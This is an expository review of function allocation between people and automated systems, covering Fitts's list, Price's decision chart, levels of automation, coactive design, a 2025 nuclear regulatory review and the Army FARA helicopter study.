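# Dividing Work and Authority Between People and Autonomous Systems: Function Allocation and the Theory of Delegation

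## What it means to divide work between people and machines

Function allocation is the part of engineering design that determines which of a system's jobs go to people, which go to machines, and which they do together. Psychologists and engineers have studied it since the early 1950s, first for air traffic control and later for cockpits, nuclear plants and undersea vehicles. The cognitive scientists Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone began a separate line of work based on delegation, in which one agent relies on another to carry out part of its plan. Researchers in both fields study who should do what and who gets to decide.

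### A shared descent

An airliner is cruising at 35,000 feet when a controller clears it to descend to 11,000. The pilot turns a knob to set the new altitude. The flight management system, a computer that stores the route, has already calculated where the descent should begin. At that point the autothrottle reduces the engines to idle and the autopilot lowers the nose, then later levels the aircraft at 11,000 feet. The pilots hardly touch the flight controls during the descent. They monitor the instruments and the weather and talk to the controller.

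Other aircraft divide the work of the same descent differently. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Approach-and-landing Accident Reduction Tool Kit* (2000) described three generations of this equipment, all in service at once. The oldest could navigate only laterally, along the route as drawn on a map, so the crew had to plan the vertical path. The newer ones also handled the vertical path.

Working out where to start the descent is a *function*, something a system must get done to meet its goals, whoever or whatever does it. Pilots did it in their heads before computers did. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), specialists identify functions by working backward from the output they want to the conditions that must hold for the system to produce it. For an aircraft to reach the runway at the right height and speed, someone or something must know the distance left, allow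 for the wind, pick the starting point and control the thrust.

*Automation* means that a machine performs such a function in place of a person. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a review by staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, bases any allocation on whether complete automation is mandatory, for example for safety, and whether it is achievable. Complete automation is rarely both, so most systems divide the work between people and machines in some way.

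*Autonomy* is harder to define. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* treats it as independence, which makes sense only once somebody has specified *from whom* and *to do what*. People also often use the word as a synonym for clever software. A spacecraft that shuts itself down when it detects a fault has high autonomy for that action, while a person who may act only on an order has very little. The autopilot in the descent adjusts the aircraft's pitch without needing anyone's approval, but it plays no part in choosing the altitude of 11,000 feet.

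Much of the later argument depends on the distinction between authority and responsibility. *Authority* belongs to whoever or whatever is assigned to decide on a function or carry it out. *Responsibility* belongs to whoever must answer for the outcome. In this example, the autopilot has authority over pitch during the descent, and the captain is responsible for the flight. An engineer can move authority from a person to a machine by changing the equipment, but responsibility comes from law and custom and usually stays where it was. A person may therefore have to answer for work that a machine did. According to *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), turning active controllers into passive monitors can be a poor design choice, especially when society still regards them as responsible for what the system does.

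Pilots, autopilot and flight management system make up a *human-machine team*, in which people and machines depend on each other's work to reach a shared goal. A soldier relies on a helmet and a map, but the National Academies committee did not count these as team members because they have no interdependent role. The committee also did not think that teammates must have equal authority or responsibility. Some researchers dislike the word "teammate". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, for example, prefers terms such as "supertools" because he thinks "teammate" misleads users about what the machine can do and who is in charge. The committee kept the word, pointing out that armed forces have long worked with animals without mistaking them for people.

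### Fitts's list

The best-known attempt to say which functions should go to people and which to machines came out of American air traffic control. In 1950 a group of ten psychologists under Paul Fitts, of Ohio State University, set out to plan research for the country's future navigation and control system, and so had to guess what people would be doing in it. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) described four possibilities: fully automatic control; automatic control with people monitoring; semi-automatic control, with people performing certain critical functions; and control by people with the help of better displays and computers. To help choose among them, the group compared people with the machines of the day.

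| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing all of it |
| Storing a great deal of information for years and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
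| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

The group admitted that the evidence for these entries was uneven. Some of it came from measurements, such as the finding that the human eye can see the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night. In another case, experimenters blindfolded and disoriented pilots, then let them see their instruments. The pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to begin righting the aircraft. An autopilot would have responded much sooner. Other claims were closer to educated guesses. The group suspected that people cope with overload better than machines in some ways, because automatic telephone exchanges had broken down completely in disasters and informed observers thought human switchboard operators would have got at least some calls through.

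Fitts and colleagues also hedged the whole comparison: it covered "present-day machines", and they said that they could not foresee what engineers would build later. (Artificial intelligence has since matched or passed people at some tasks in the left-hand column, one of several objections to such lists that the next section takes up.)

The group was much less tentative about monitoring. People grow bored when they have little to do, and sometimes fall asleep, and a controller who has lost track of the traffic cannot take over sensibly in an emergency. So the group proposed to reverse the usual arrangement and have machines monitor people. Equipment should, for example, prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of airspace. The railways already worked roughly this way, with people moving the traffic and automatic devices guarding against collisions. Morris Viteles,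 who chaired the committee that sponsored the study, expected readers to dispute the claim that people are extremely poor monitors, and the group listed it among the hypotheses that still needed testing.

### Two strategies for using such a list

Designers could use the list as a procedure for allocating functions. In the *comparison strategy*, the designer takes each function in turn and gives it to whichever performs it better, the person or the machine. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, de Winter and Dodou (2011) call this the literal interpretation. "Better" can include cost. In the HFES description, the designer considers whether automation or human participation would meet each subgoal more reliably and economically.

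The *leftover strategy* needs no comparison at all. The designer automates everything that the available technology can handle, and people get what remains.

The two strategies assign most functions the same way, but they differ when a machine can do a job acceptably and a person can do it better. Suppose that software can steer an airliner around a thunderstorm, but an experienced crew finds smoother and shorter detours. The comparison strategy assigns the detour to the crew, while the leftover strategy assigns it to the software. As machines improve, such cases become rarer and the two strategies converge on the same design.

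Fitts's group had not gone as far as either. They called their findings a starting point and said a designer would also have to weigh the cost of equipment, operator training time, maintenance, and how many years a person can last in the job (many controllers told them that fifteen years was a long time). They thought that, for a fixed budget, one combination of people and machines would probably maximise efficiency, and a two-column table could not identify it. They also wanted human tasks to be active and interesting, which the leftover strategy does nothing to ensure. Fitts himself later described the list-making as "trivial and somewhat misleading". De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a theory that explains which functions designers have automated, but not as a guide to the next design.

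### Levels and stages of automation

Both strategies assign each function wholly to one side, but people and machines often share a function. A computer can propose a course of action and wait for a person to agree, or act first and report later. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, needed a way to describe these in-between arrangements. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and arms that a person directs from a distance, and computers were starting to take over some of this control. One experimental arm of the period could unscrew a nut by itself, repeatedly gripping, turning and pulling until the nut came away without resistance. The operator could interrupt at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

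Their scale has ten steps:

1. The person does the whole job, up to the point of handing it to the computer to execute.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not carry it out.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
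6. The computer selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and reports only if it determines that the person should know.
10. The computer determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it.

The seemingly small step from level 5 to level 6 changes a good deal, because if the person is distracted, the action now goes ahead instead of not happening. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns about the work, which matters a great deal to somebody who must answer for the result.

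A single number for the level of automation doesn't show which parts of the work the machine does, and a machine may do most of the looking and none of the acting. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation. *Information acquisition* is sensing and gathering data. *Information analysis* is drawing inferences from the data, including predictions. *Decision selection* is choosing among possible actions, and *action implementation* is carrying out the choice. The model was meant to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate, and how far.

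The collision-avoidance system on an airliner shows how the level of automation can differ between stages. Acquisition and analysis are almost fully automatic, since the system queries the radio transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates how soon one will come dangerously close. If the danger is real, it selects a manoeuvre, such as a climb, and announces it to the crew, which is about level 4 for decision selection. On most airliners the pilot then flies the climb by hand, which puts action implementation near the bottom of the scale. The autopilot in the descent has nearly the opposite profile, since it carries out the action while the controller and the pilot choose the altitude.

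### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), a British psychologist who studied the operators of industrial processes, described what happens to the operator's job as more of the work is automated. Her paper, "Ironies of automation", gave the problem its name. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates her argument that the operator's remaining contribution becomes more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced, because the operator must judge whether the automation is working correctly and step in when it isn't. A designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves that person the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, often without adequate support. Operators are left to monitor, which people do badly, and to take over, which requires skills they no longer practise. Bainbridge gives the example of changing the level of a process. An experienced operator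 makes a few well-timed adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new value, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects, and overshoots again. A once-experienced operator who has spent years watching automatic equipment may now perform like an inexperienced one. When that person takes over and the output starts to swing, it is hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or the adjustment was clumsy, and the extra corrections add to the workload at a bad moment. Fitts's group had warned in 1951 that pilots who rely on the autopilot may lose some of their skill at flying by hand.

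### Kinds of evidence

Bainbridge's case is largely an argument, supported by findings about operators. Such an argument can expose a conflict inside a design policy, such as relying on a person for emergencies while taking away that person's chances to practice, but it can't establish how often the conflict causes harm, or how much. Much of the field is similar. Dickerson and colleagues found that many of the allocation methods published since 1983 are qualitative and descriptive.

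A *design case* reports what happened when a team applied a method to a real project, as Emilie Roth and colleagues did for an Army helicopter. It can show that the method is workable and that it revealed problems the team would otherwise have missed. It seldom shows that one method is better than another, because the same project is not repeated with a different method. *Formal theory*, which includes Castelfranchi and Falcone's work on delegation, defines terms precisely and derives what follows from them. It does not show whether people and machines behave as the definitions require.

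Researchers can use *simulation* to work out the consequences of their assumptions and to test thousands of divisions of labour that would be impractical to build. The results are only as accurate as the assumptions. De Winter and Dodou describe a model that estimated workload from the driver's age, the car's speed and the curvature of the road, then calculated how long an in-car system should wait between messages. The estimate was precise, but they doubted that it would hold outside the laboratory, where many other things affect a driver.

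Unlike any of these, an *experiment* can change the division of work, hold other conditions steady, and measure the effect on performance, but it usually requires simplifying the task. In an exchange over levels of automation, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with the researcher David Kaber that the field should move away from constrained artificial situations and toward the problems that designers of real systems face. Time also limits what an experiment can measure. An afternoon in a simulator can show whether people notice an alarm, but not how ten years of monitoring affects their skill.

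*Surveys* collect what people believe or report about themselves. *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List* asked 249 engineering students whether people or machines now perform better on each of Fitts's eleven statements. The answers are good evidence of what engineering students think of machines, but much weaker evidence of what machines can do.

The remaining source of evidence is the accident record, which is valuable because it covers real systems with real consequences. Investigators can often reconstruct minute by minute how a crew lost track of what the automation was doing. But the same division of work may have succeeded on thousands of other flights, or a pilot may have corrected its failures on some of them, and those flights rarely produce such a detailed report.

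## Capability lists, levels of automation and the case for designing around interdependence

Fitts's list is little help when the person and the machine are both good at a job, or both bad at it. *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions to Human or Automatic Control* (Pulliam, Price and colleagues, 1983) gives the examples of sorting objects by size at low speed, which both do very well, and weighing many competing values, which suits neither. The team therefore rated people and machines separately and plotted the two ratings against each other. Many engineers know this plot as Price's decision matrix, after a 1985 article by team member Harold Price.

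### Price's chart

The horizontal axis of the chart shows how well people would perform a function, from unsatisfactory to excellent, and the vertical axis shows the same for a machine. Each function is a point, and the designer uses its position to decide what to do with the function.

| Where the function falls | What the designer does |
|---|---|
| Machine acceptable, people unacceptable | Automates it |
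| People acceptable, machine unacceptable | Gives it to people |
| Both unacceptable | Redesigns it, or keeps it only as a last resort |
| Both acceptable, one much better | Normally gives it to the better one |
| Both acceptable, little between them | Decides on other grounds, such as cost, workers' preferences or experience with proven designs |

Points can move. In the early days of flying, piloting an aircraft belonged in the corner where both do badly.

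The axes have no numbers because Pulliam and colleagues thought nobody could measure either kind of performance well enough to supply them. They left the ratings to a small team of engineers and human-factors specialists, whose chairman made the final decision. The team was to spend only a few minutes on each function at first, then test the whole set of allocations more severely and start again where a test failed.

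In a pressurised-water nuclear reactor, hot radioactive water runs through thousands of thin tubes inside a steam generator and boils the clean water around them. If a tube ruptures, radioactive water escapes into the steam. The reactor normally shuts down automatically, but operators still have to isolate the damaged generator. According to Dickerson and colleagues, they follow written procedures to cut off its main feedwater, close its steam and drain valves, and redirect auxiliary feedwater to the other generators.

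Automation would be mandatory for this function if the conditions were dangerous to people, the job demanded superhuman speed, or law or policy required it. We can assume that none of these holds, since the operators work from a control room and have time to act. A person would be mandatory if a law or labour agreement required one, or if people needed to keep control of basic policy, such as whether the plant runs at all. We can assume that none of these conditions holds either.

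The team now breaks the function into sensing, interpreting, deciding and controlling, and finds that it has two different parts. Somebody has to work out which generator has ruptured, perhaps from conflicting readings, and then the valves have to be closed in a fixed sequence. Under the procedure, the team splits such a function and rates the parts separately. Suppose the team rates people good and the machine only passable at finding the rupture, but the machine excellent and people fair at closing the valves quickly. The operators then find the rupture and the machine closes the valves. Better diagnostic software would move finding the rupture up the chart into the band where people and the machine differ little in ability.

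For some functions in that band, Pulliam and colleagues recommended giving the crew some work that a machine could do equally well, provided that the work is not trivial or demeaning. Comparing people with machines would not, on its own, lead to this recommendation. The reasons for it are that the crew is already there and being paid, and that the work keeps their picture of the plant's state up to date. The later tests also covered whether operators would know enough about the plant and find the job satisfying.

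It is much less clear that anyone allocated functions this carefully in practice. *The Allocation of Functions in Man-Machine Systems*, by Price and Pulliam, describes their company's search through the histories of recent American weapons programmes. Defence regulations required designers to allocate functions as a design step, yet the company found no case in which anyone had done so systematically for a whole system. Price and Pulliam blamed the lack of a recognised method. Most existing methods had never reached a usable form, or depended on large collections of human performance data that did not exist.

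### The case against lists and levels

To compare a person and a machine in adjacent columns, a designer must describe both in the same terms, and those terms, such as speed, force, storage and accuracy, tend to suit the machine. The psychologist Nehemiah Jordan objected in 1963 that if people can be compared to machines, machines can replace them. Fitts had observed a year earlier that if psychologists understood how people perform a function well enough to model it mathematically, engineers could presumably build a device that did it as well or better. In that case, the human column contains only the functions that psychologists cannot yet explain. According to *The ironies of human factors*, one practical consequence is that specialists try to use training, design and automation to make people perform as reliably as the equipment beside them.

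De Winter and Dodou answer that the list credits people with abilities, such as inductive reasoning and judgment, that nobody in 1951 could describe mechanically. This defence is fair to Fitts, but it depends on what machines cannot yet do. De Winter and Dodou noted in 2011 that machine learning had enabled computers to reason inductively, and that computers could beat people at chess and, in some conditions, at recognising faces. In 2025 Dickerson and colleagues wrote that machines rival or exceed people at some tasks once thought uniquely human, and that comparing people with machines may no longer have a role in allocating tasks.

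Another objection is that allocating functions one by one assumes they can be cleanly separated. Pulliam and colleagues knew that this assumption was a convenience. They called a function an artificial construct and warned that there may be more than one way to divide a system into functions. In the steam generator, the decision to close the valves depends on how certain the diagnosis is, and the plant's response to the valves provides evidence about the diagnosis. If a person does one task and a machine does the other, this information has to pass between them, and the chart does not show how.

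Joe, O'Hara and colleagues (2015), in *Function allocation for humans and automation in the context of team dynamics*, argue that allocation methods nearly always rate people as individuals and assume that a crew will work well together. A crew whose members distrust each other, or communicate badly under time pressure, may perform far worse than expected from the ratings used to assign it the function. What improves a human team will not necessarily improve a team that includes automation, since good leadership has no effect on an automatic controller. Joe and colleagues draw on research about human teams, and do not show that considering team dynamics would have led a designer to allocate anything differently.

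Dekker and Woods (2002) made the most influential attack on capability lists in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"). They argued that a machine never simply replaces the person who used to do the work. Automation changes the rest of the job, and people have to adapt their skills and routines to it, so a designer cannot decide how to divide the work by counting who does what. They proposed a different question about people and machines, "How do we make them get along together?"

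Pulliam and colleagues had already described such a case. An automatic controller holds the coolant in part of a reactor at a set level. When a small leak begins, the controller replaces the lost coolant from the reserves, so the level stays constant and the operator notices nothing. When the alarms finally go off, the operator first calls for more coolant from reserves that are already exhausted. The controller worked as designed, but an operator adjusting the level by hand would probably have noticed the leak. Noticing leaks had never been listed as a function, so nobody could allocate it. Automating the level control creates a new task, monitoring the reserves, which somebody must recognise before an accident.

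Levels of automation avoid the all-or-nothing choice, and function allocation, supervisory control, adjustable autonomy and several other approaches used them both to measure the machine and to decide who should do which task. But Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011), thought that a level describes the machine's share of the work and leaves most of the person's job unspecified. For example, software at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale might announce that it is about to isolate a steam generator and go ahead unless an operator objects. The designer still has to work out what the operators must see to be able to object, how long they need, and what they should do if they object when half of the valves have closed.

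Some people who tried to use levels of automation gave up on them. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, cite a 2013 report on flight-deck automation by a US Federal Aviation Administration working group. Several airlines had begun with policies that defined levels as a strict ladder. But pilots could switch on the autopilot, autothrottle and flight management system independently, and no single ladder ranked all the combinations. The airlines rewrote their policies so that pilots could choose whatever combination suited the situation. Jamieson also attended a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, where the speaker asked whether anyone present found levels useful and nobody said yes. The workshop response is weak evidence, and the airlines' experience counts for more because they had trained crews and flown with the scheme before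 changing it.

### What the defenders reply

One argument for the Fitts list is its continued use. De Winter and Dodou cite a 1997 review in which practitioners reported that the list and its variants were still the most widely used technique for allocating functions, and they attribute this to its simplicity and breadth. Researchers seeking more precision built models of workload, attention or task-switching, but each model applied to fewer situations than the list. A theory that tried to include fatigue, training, cost, organisation and everything else critics found missing from the list could describe any case after the fact but would predict very little.

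They also ask the critics a good question, whether an engineer can use theories of cooperation and teamwork to decide if a particular function should be automated. Mostly the engineer cannot, and it is hard to say what observation would prove these theories wrong. The researcher Gavan Lintern similarly argued, about Dekker and Woods, that nobody who wants to work with engineers can refuse to discuss who does what.

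The positive case for the list is weaker. De Winter and Dodou judge it by six criteria for scientific theories, but several of these, such as simplicity and interpretability, concern its form. Only descriptive adequacy and generalisability directly concern how well it matches the world. To show that it fits, they quote other researchers' accounts of how designers usually divide the work, with routine tasks going to machines and diagnosis and planning to people. They did not survey a sample of systems themselves. The argument also risks being circular. If "better" can include cheaper, and designers automate whatever a machine does better, then almost any machine that is installed by choice will confirm the theory.

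David Kaber, an engineer who helped to devise a rival scale of levels of automation in the 1990s, led a 2018 exchange about whether the field should keep such levels. He conceded much to the critics. According to EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he listed among their complaints that levels do not show who is responsible for the outcome and do not address the right design question. He also accepted that individual experiments on levels had produced conflicting results. He still wanted to keep levels because they are handy and designers have nothing better, but he proposed defining them more finely and connecting them to better data. Mica Endsley, who had devised the rival scale with him, defended levels in the same exchange as a central part of designing an autonomous system.

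Jamieson and Skraaning were not persuaded. They doubted that a model that predicted poorly could be very useful, and noted that most of the experiments supporting it had used students doing laboratory tasks. Kaber had warned against discarding what was good in the approach along with its flaws, and they replied that the approach was already 65 years old. Price had written in 1985 that the performance data such methods need "probably never will" exist, and more than thirty years later Jamieson and Skraaning thought he was right.

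Kaber also pointed to the levels of driving automation published by SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineering, as a sign that practitioners find such scales useful. A shared vocabulary helps manufacturers and regulators talk to each other, but a scale can provide one without predicting how a driver will behave. The SAE scheme also achieves its tidiness partly by leaving things out. Jamieson and Skraaning note that it omits automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both help control the car.

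The lack of a better alternative is a reason for an engineer with a deadline to use levels of automation, since the engineer has to start somewhere and can correct a rough allocation later. But it is not evidence a researcher can use to show that the levels predict anything.

### Coactive design

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and their colleagues offered a replacement called *coactive design*, in which the designer starts from *interdependence*, the ways in which team members need or can use each other's support. This includes support that is useful but not required. A person who can lift a box alone may still work faster or drop fewer boxes with a robot's help. A designer who asks only whether each party can do the job will miss this opportunity.

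Any such support depends on three properties of the team:

- *Observability* means that each member can see what the others are doing and the relevant part of what they know.
- *Predictability* means that each can tell what the others will do next, well enough to plan around it.
- *Directability* means that each can change what the others do, and can take direction in turn.

In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) had earlier argued that an automated team player needs observability and directability. They counted seeing what the machine will do next as part of observability. Johnson and colleagues made predictability a separate requirement and applied all three in both directions, so the machine also needs information about the people. In the coolant example, the operator cannot see the controller drawing on the reserves. If the operator then opens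 a valve by hand, the controller cannot register why and may counteract the change.

The main tool is the *interdependence analysis table*, which Johnson and colleagues set out in full in 2014. A designer fills it in as follows:

1. Divide the task into subtasks, and list the capacities that each one requires, such as sensing something, knowing something or being able to move something.
2. Write down the possible arrangements of the team. In one, the person performs the subtask and the machine supports; in another, they change places.
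3. For each capacity, rate the performer. Green means that it can do everything alone, yellow that it can do so but not with complete reliability, orange that it can contribute but needs help, and red that it cannot do it.
4. Rate the supporter on a matching scale. Green means that its help could make the work more efficient, yellow that its help could make the work more reliable, orange that its help is essential, and red that it cannot help.
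5. Choose which of these relationships to support, and write down what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct for them to work.

In one row for the ruptured steam generator, a designer might enter the subtask of finding out which generator is leaking.

| Capacity required | Crew performs, software supports | Software performs, crew supports | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
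| Interpreting radiation and water-level readings | Crew yellow: can do it, but may misread a trend when many alarms sound. Software yellow: can make the crew more reliable by comparing trends | Software yellow: can do it, but a failed sensor may mislead it. Crew yellow: can make it more reliable by checking for a failed sensor | The crew can see which readings the software used, knows which valves it will close and when, and can name a different generator before it does. The software receives any correction that the crew makes |

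Price's chart placed this subtask at a single point, which assigned it to the operators. The row keeps both arrangements open. The two parties also tend to fail for different reasons, the crew through overload and the software through bad data, so each can catch some of the other's mistakes, and the crew could take over the diagnosis if a sensor failed. The last column lists the displays and controls that must be built to support this. A red rating for the supporter beside a yellow one for the performer would have shown the designer that nobody could catch an error.

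Designers still allocate work when they use coactive design. The columns name a performer, and the colours rest on the same kind of expert judgment as the positions on Price's chart. The method needs much more of this judgment, because the team rates every capacity for every arrangement, and a large system has thousands of capacities. But it also produces a list of requirements for the interactions between people and machines, which designers using capability lists or levels of automation have to discover by other means. Roth and colleagues later used interdependence analysis in this way on an Army helicopter.

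Johnson and colleagues cited a competition win as evidence that the method works. They had used the method to prepare for the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, and their team came first. In the contest, 26 teams operated a simulated humanoid robot through three disaster-response tasks. But the winning team's members were also very good roboticists, and nobody reran the contest with the same people and a different design method, so it is unclear how much the method contributed to the win.

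### The 2025 nuclear review

Nuclear regulators have a practical interest in this dispute because they must judge allocations that other people have made, using methods that date from Price's time. For the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Dickerson and colleagues searched the literature published since 1983 for anything that might justify updating those methods.

After removing duplicates, they had 8,729 records. They cut these to 2,088 by reading titles and to 638 by reading abstracts. After reading full texts and following up reference lists, they had 123 sources. To keep the work manageable, they had skipped any search term that returned more than 1,000 results, which ruled out some of the most obvious terms. The keyword search had evidently missed many relevant sources, since the reference lists supplied 44 that met their criteria.

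About 39% of the 123 sources used qualitative methods, 24% used quantitative methods, 27% used a mixture, and the rest fitted none of these categories. Dickerson and colleagues wondered whether computers and cheap simulation had made quantitative methods more common, but they found no significant trend (the correlation between year and type of method was 0.04).

Levels of automation were the dominant topic, with 112 of the sources discussing them. Few mentioned Fitts's list by name, but its practice of dividing work by comparing the capabilities of people and machines persisted. Nearly all the papers on keeping people involved gave routine work to the machine and reserved decisions for people, especially where the risks were high. Most favoured levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts with a person's approval or unless a person stops it. Dickerson and colleagues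 attribute the preference for human decision-makers to machines' inadequate judgment. This reason also depends on comparing capabilities, so it will hold only while machines' judgment is worse than people's. The case for people keeping authority over such decisions permanently needs a different reason, such as who is responsible for the outcome.

The figure of 112 shows that levels are popular, which no one disputed. It may also overstate their popularity in the field as a whole, because Dickerson and colleagues left out research on driving. They reasoned that a driver's tasks differ too much from a plant operator's, but they also report that frameworks based on supervision and joint control are most common in driving research. A review that included this research would probably have found more alternatives to levels, as well as a large body of work on people who supervise automation and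 must suddenly take over.

Companies that want to build a reactor in the United States have to show the NRC how they allocated its functions. The NRC's reviewers use guidance called NUREG-0711, last revised in 2012, which covers two analyses in the applicant's human-factors programme. In the functional requirements analysis, the applicant identifies what the plant must do to meet its goals, safety above all. In the function allocation, the applicant divides that work between operators and machines. The main technical basis for the allocation guidance is a 1983 literature review. An earlier evaluation for the NRC found NUREG-0711 good enough for reviewing some features of automation that adapts during operation, such as how operators monitor it and detect its failures, but inadequate on what should trigger a change in the allocation and on operators whose roles shift as a result.

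Newer reactors raise a problem that neither Fitts nor Price had to consider, because some of their safety functions need neither a person nor a control system. In many reactors, the nuclear reaction slows as the fuel heats up. In some designs, water circulates through the core without a pump because hot water rises. Price's chart has one axis for people and one for machines, so it leaves out functions performed by physical processes such as convection. Under a rule that the NRC proposed in October 2024, applicants for advanced reactors would have to identify the plant's safety functions and allocate them among people, automation, engineered safety features and the physics of the reactor.

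Dickerson and colleagues want future methods to consider all of these for the same job. They also want designers to trace human errors made long before an emergency, because a cooling system that needs no operator can still fail if a maintenance worker left a valve closed.

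## Roth and colleagues' approach to function allocation, applied to an Army helicopter

A designer who accepts the criticisms of lists and levels still has to choose a method, and each available method covers only part of the problem. In a 2019 review in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, Roth, Sushereba and Militello, with Julie Diiulio and Katie Ernst, found that most published projects had used only one method. Interviews with pilots can show what makes a mission hard, but not whether one pilot could manage it with better software. A workload model can estimate how busy that pilot would be, but not whether the pilot could tell what the software was doing.

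### Four linked activities

Roth and colleagues recommended combining methods in four activities. The table matches each activity with the methods the same group used in its work on an Army helicopter.

| Activity | Question for the designer | Methods in the helicopter project | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing operational demands and work requirements | What does the work require, and what makes it hard? | Interviews, abstraction hierarchy | A description of goals, functions and mental demands |
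| Exploring alternative distributions of work | Who could do each function, and when? | Contextual activity templates | Several candidate teams |
| Examining interdependencies | What support do team members need from each other? | Interdependence analysis | Requirements for displays, controls and backup |
| Exploring the trade-space | What does each candidate team gain and lose? | Workload models, a workshop | A comparison of the teams and their risks |

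The third activity covers both routine work and *off-nominal conditions*, situations the designers did not anticipate. The *trade-space* in the fourth is the set of possible divisions of work and the gains and losses of each. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) takes the review's main conclusion to be that allocating functions is fundamentally about exploring alternatives and finding the trade-offs between them.

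The designer allocates one function at a time with Price's chart, but compares whole teams in the trade-space. A team that does one function worse than the others may still be the best choice, because its members have time to catch each other's mistakes.

### Two pilots, one or none

The helicopter was the Future Attack Reconnaissance Aircraft, or FARA, which the US Army planned as part of its Future Vertical Lift programme. According to C4ISRNET's *Future Army recon helicopter will still need pilots, study finds* (2023), it was to succeed the Kiowa, a scout helicopter the Army had retired nearly a decade earlier.

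Army helicopters usually carry two qualified pilots, one to fly and one to manage everything else. The Army wanted new aircraft that could fly with two pilots, one, or possibly none, depending on the mission. With nobody on board, remote operators on the ground or in another aircraft would take charge. *Envisioning User Requirements for First-of-a-Kind Future Rotorcraft* describes how Sushereba, Militello and colleagues, including Roth, advised the Army on this choice.

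Existing crews already had to search and combine data from many separate systems, and the resulting overload had reached a "tipping point", according to an Army statement quoted by FlightGlobal. The new aircraft would bring in more data and carry *air-launched effects*, small drones that the helicopter releases in flight and the crew then directs. Removing a pilot would leave one person to handle all of this unless software took over much of it.

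### Studying work that does not yet exist

The team could not observe crews flying FARA because the aircraft did not exist. They could study Black Hawk and Apache pilots, but the new equipment would change the work. David Woods and Sidney Dekker had named this the *envisioned world problem* in 2000. They listed four weaknesses in people's ideas about future systems. There are usually many competing versions of the future, and each lacks detail. These ideas easily lose touch with research, and their advocates grow too confident that a new technology will have only the effects they predicted.

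Sushereba and colleagues borrowed a way of thinking about the problem from Matthew Miller and Karen Feigh, who had studied human spaceflight. On a chart with the work on the horizontal axis and the technology on the vertical axis, today's system is at the bottom left and the future system is at the top right. A developer can move up first, by building a new device and then fitting it into the work, or across first, by working out what people will need to do and then building technology to support it.

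An infrared sensor shows how the technology-first route can go wrong. Black Hawk helicopters flying medical evacuations in Afghanistan often had to land in clouds of dust thrown up by their own rotors. The sensor could see through the dust, but many pilots chose to fly without it. Its installers had put it low on the landing strut, where a hard landing could break it, and the Army classed damage to it as the most serious grade of accident, so pilots had to change how they landed to protect it. The Army had also never certified the sensor as a primary flight display, so pilots could use it to keep track of the ground and obstacles but not to land in the dust.

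The sensor was clearly better than a pilot's eyes at seeing through dust, the one capability that mattered, so a designer working from Fitts's list would have had every reason to install it. The problems came from the position of the mount, the accident rules and the certification, which a comparison of people with machines does not cover.

For the work-first route, Sushereba and colleagues give the example of a program that Army commanders used to manage flights and maintenance. Developers went to commanders in Afghanistan and asked what would help. The commanders wanted support in choosing which pilots to put together for a mission, given each pilot's experience and recent practice with equipment such as night-vision goggles. The developers patched the program, and the Army later fielded new software that included the feature. This went well, but patching a program that people already use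 is much less risky than putting a new sensor on the outside of a helicopter, so the two cases aren't closely comparable. Two hand-picked cases also can't establish how often either route succeeds.

There is more reason to start with the work when the technology is undecided, as it was with FARA. The team interviewed Army officials about their plans, read Army doctrine and wrote a description of the future setting and the aircraft's core missions, including attack and reconnaissance. They then gave the description to programme leaders and other experts to correct. The description could still be wrong, but it would give everyone a shared picture of the future to debate.

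### Analysing operational demands and work requirements

The team relied mainly on *cognitive task analysis*, a family of interview methods for finding out what experts notice, judge and decide while they work. Experts often can't explain in general how they decide, because much of their skill has become automatic, so the interviewer asks about a particular incident that tested them. In one common form, the critical decision method, the interviewer and the expert establish what happened, build a timeline, and then go back over each turning point. The interviewer might ask a pilot what they saw, what else it might have meant, and what a less experienced pilot would have missed.

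Sushereba and colleagues added questions about the future, such as how an imagined technology might have helped or hurt in the incident, and what would have changed with a different crew. The answers are limited because a pilot can recall a past incident but has to guess how it would have gone with one pilot and a swarm of drones.

The Army had no experts in some of the future work. As far as the team knew, nobody in the Army conducted electronic warfare, such as jamming an enemy's radar, from a helicopter, so the team interviewed a Navy specialist. They also looked at laboratory simulations in which pilots controlled several unmanned aircraft at once, which gave them some evidence from observed performance.

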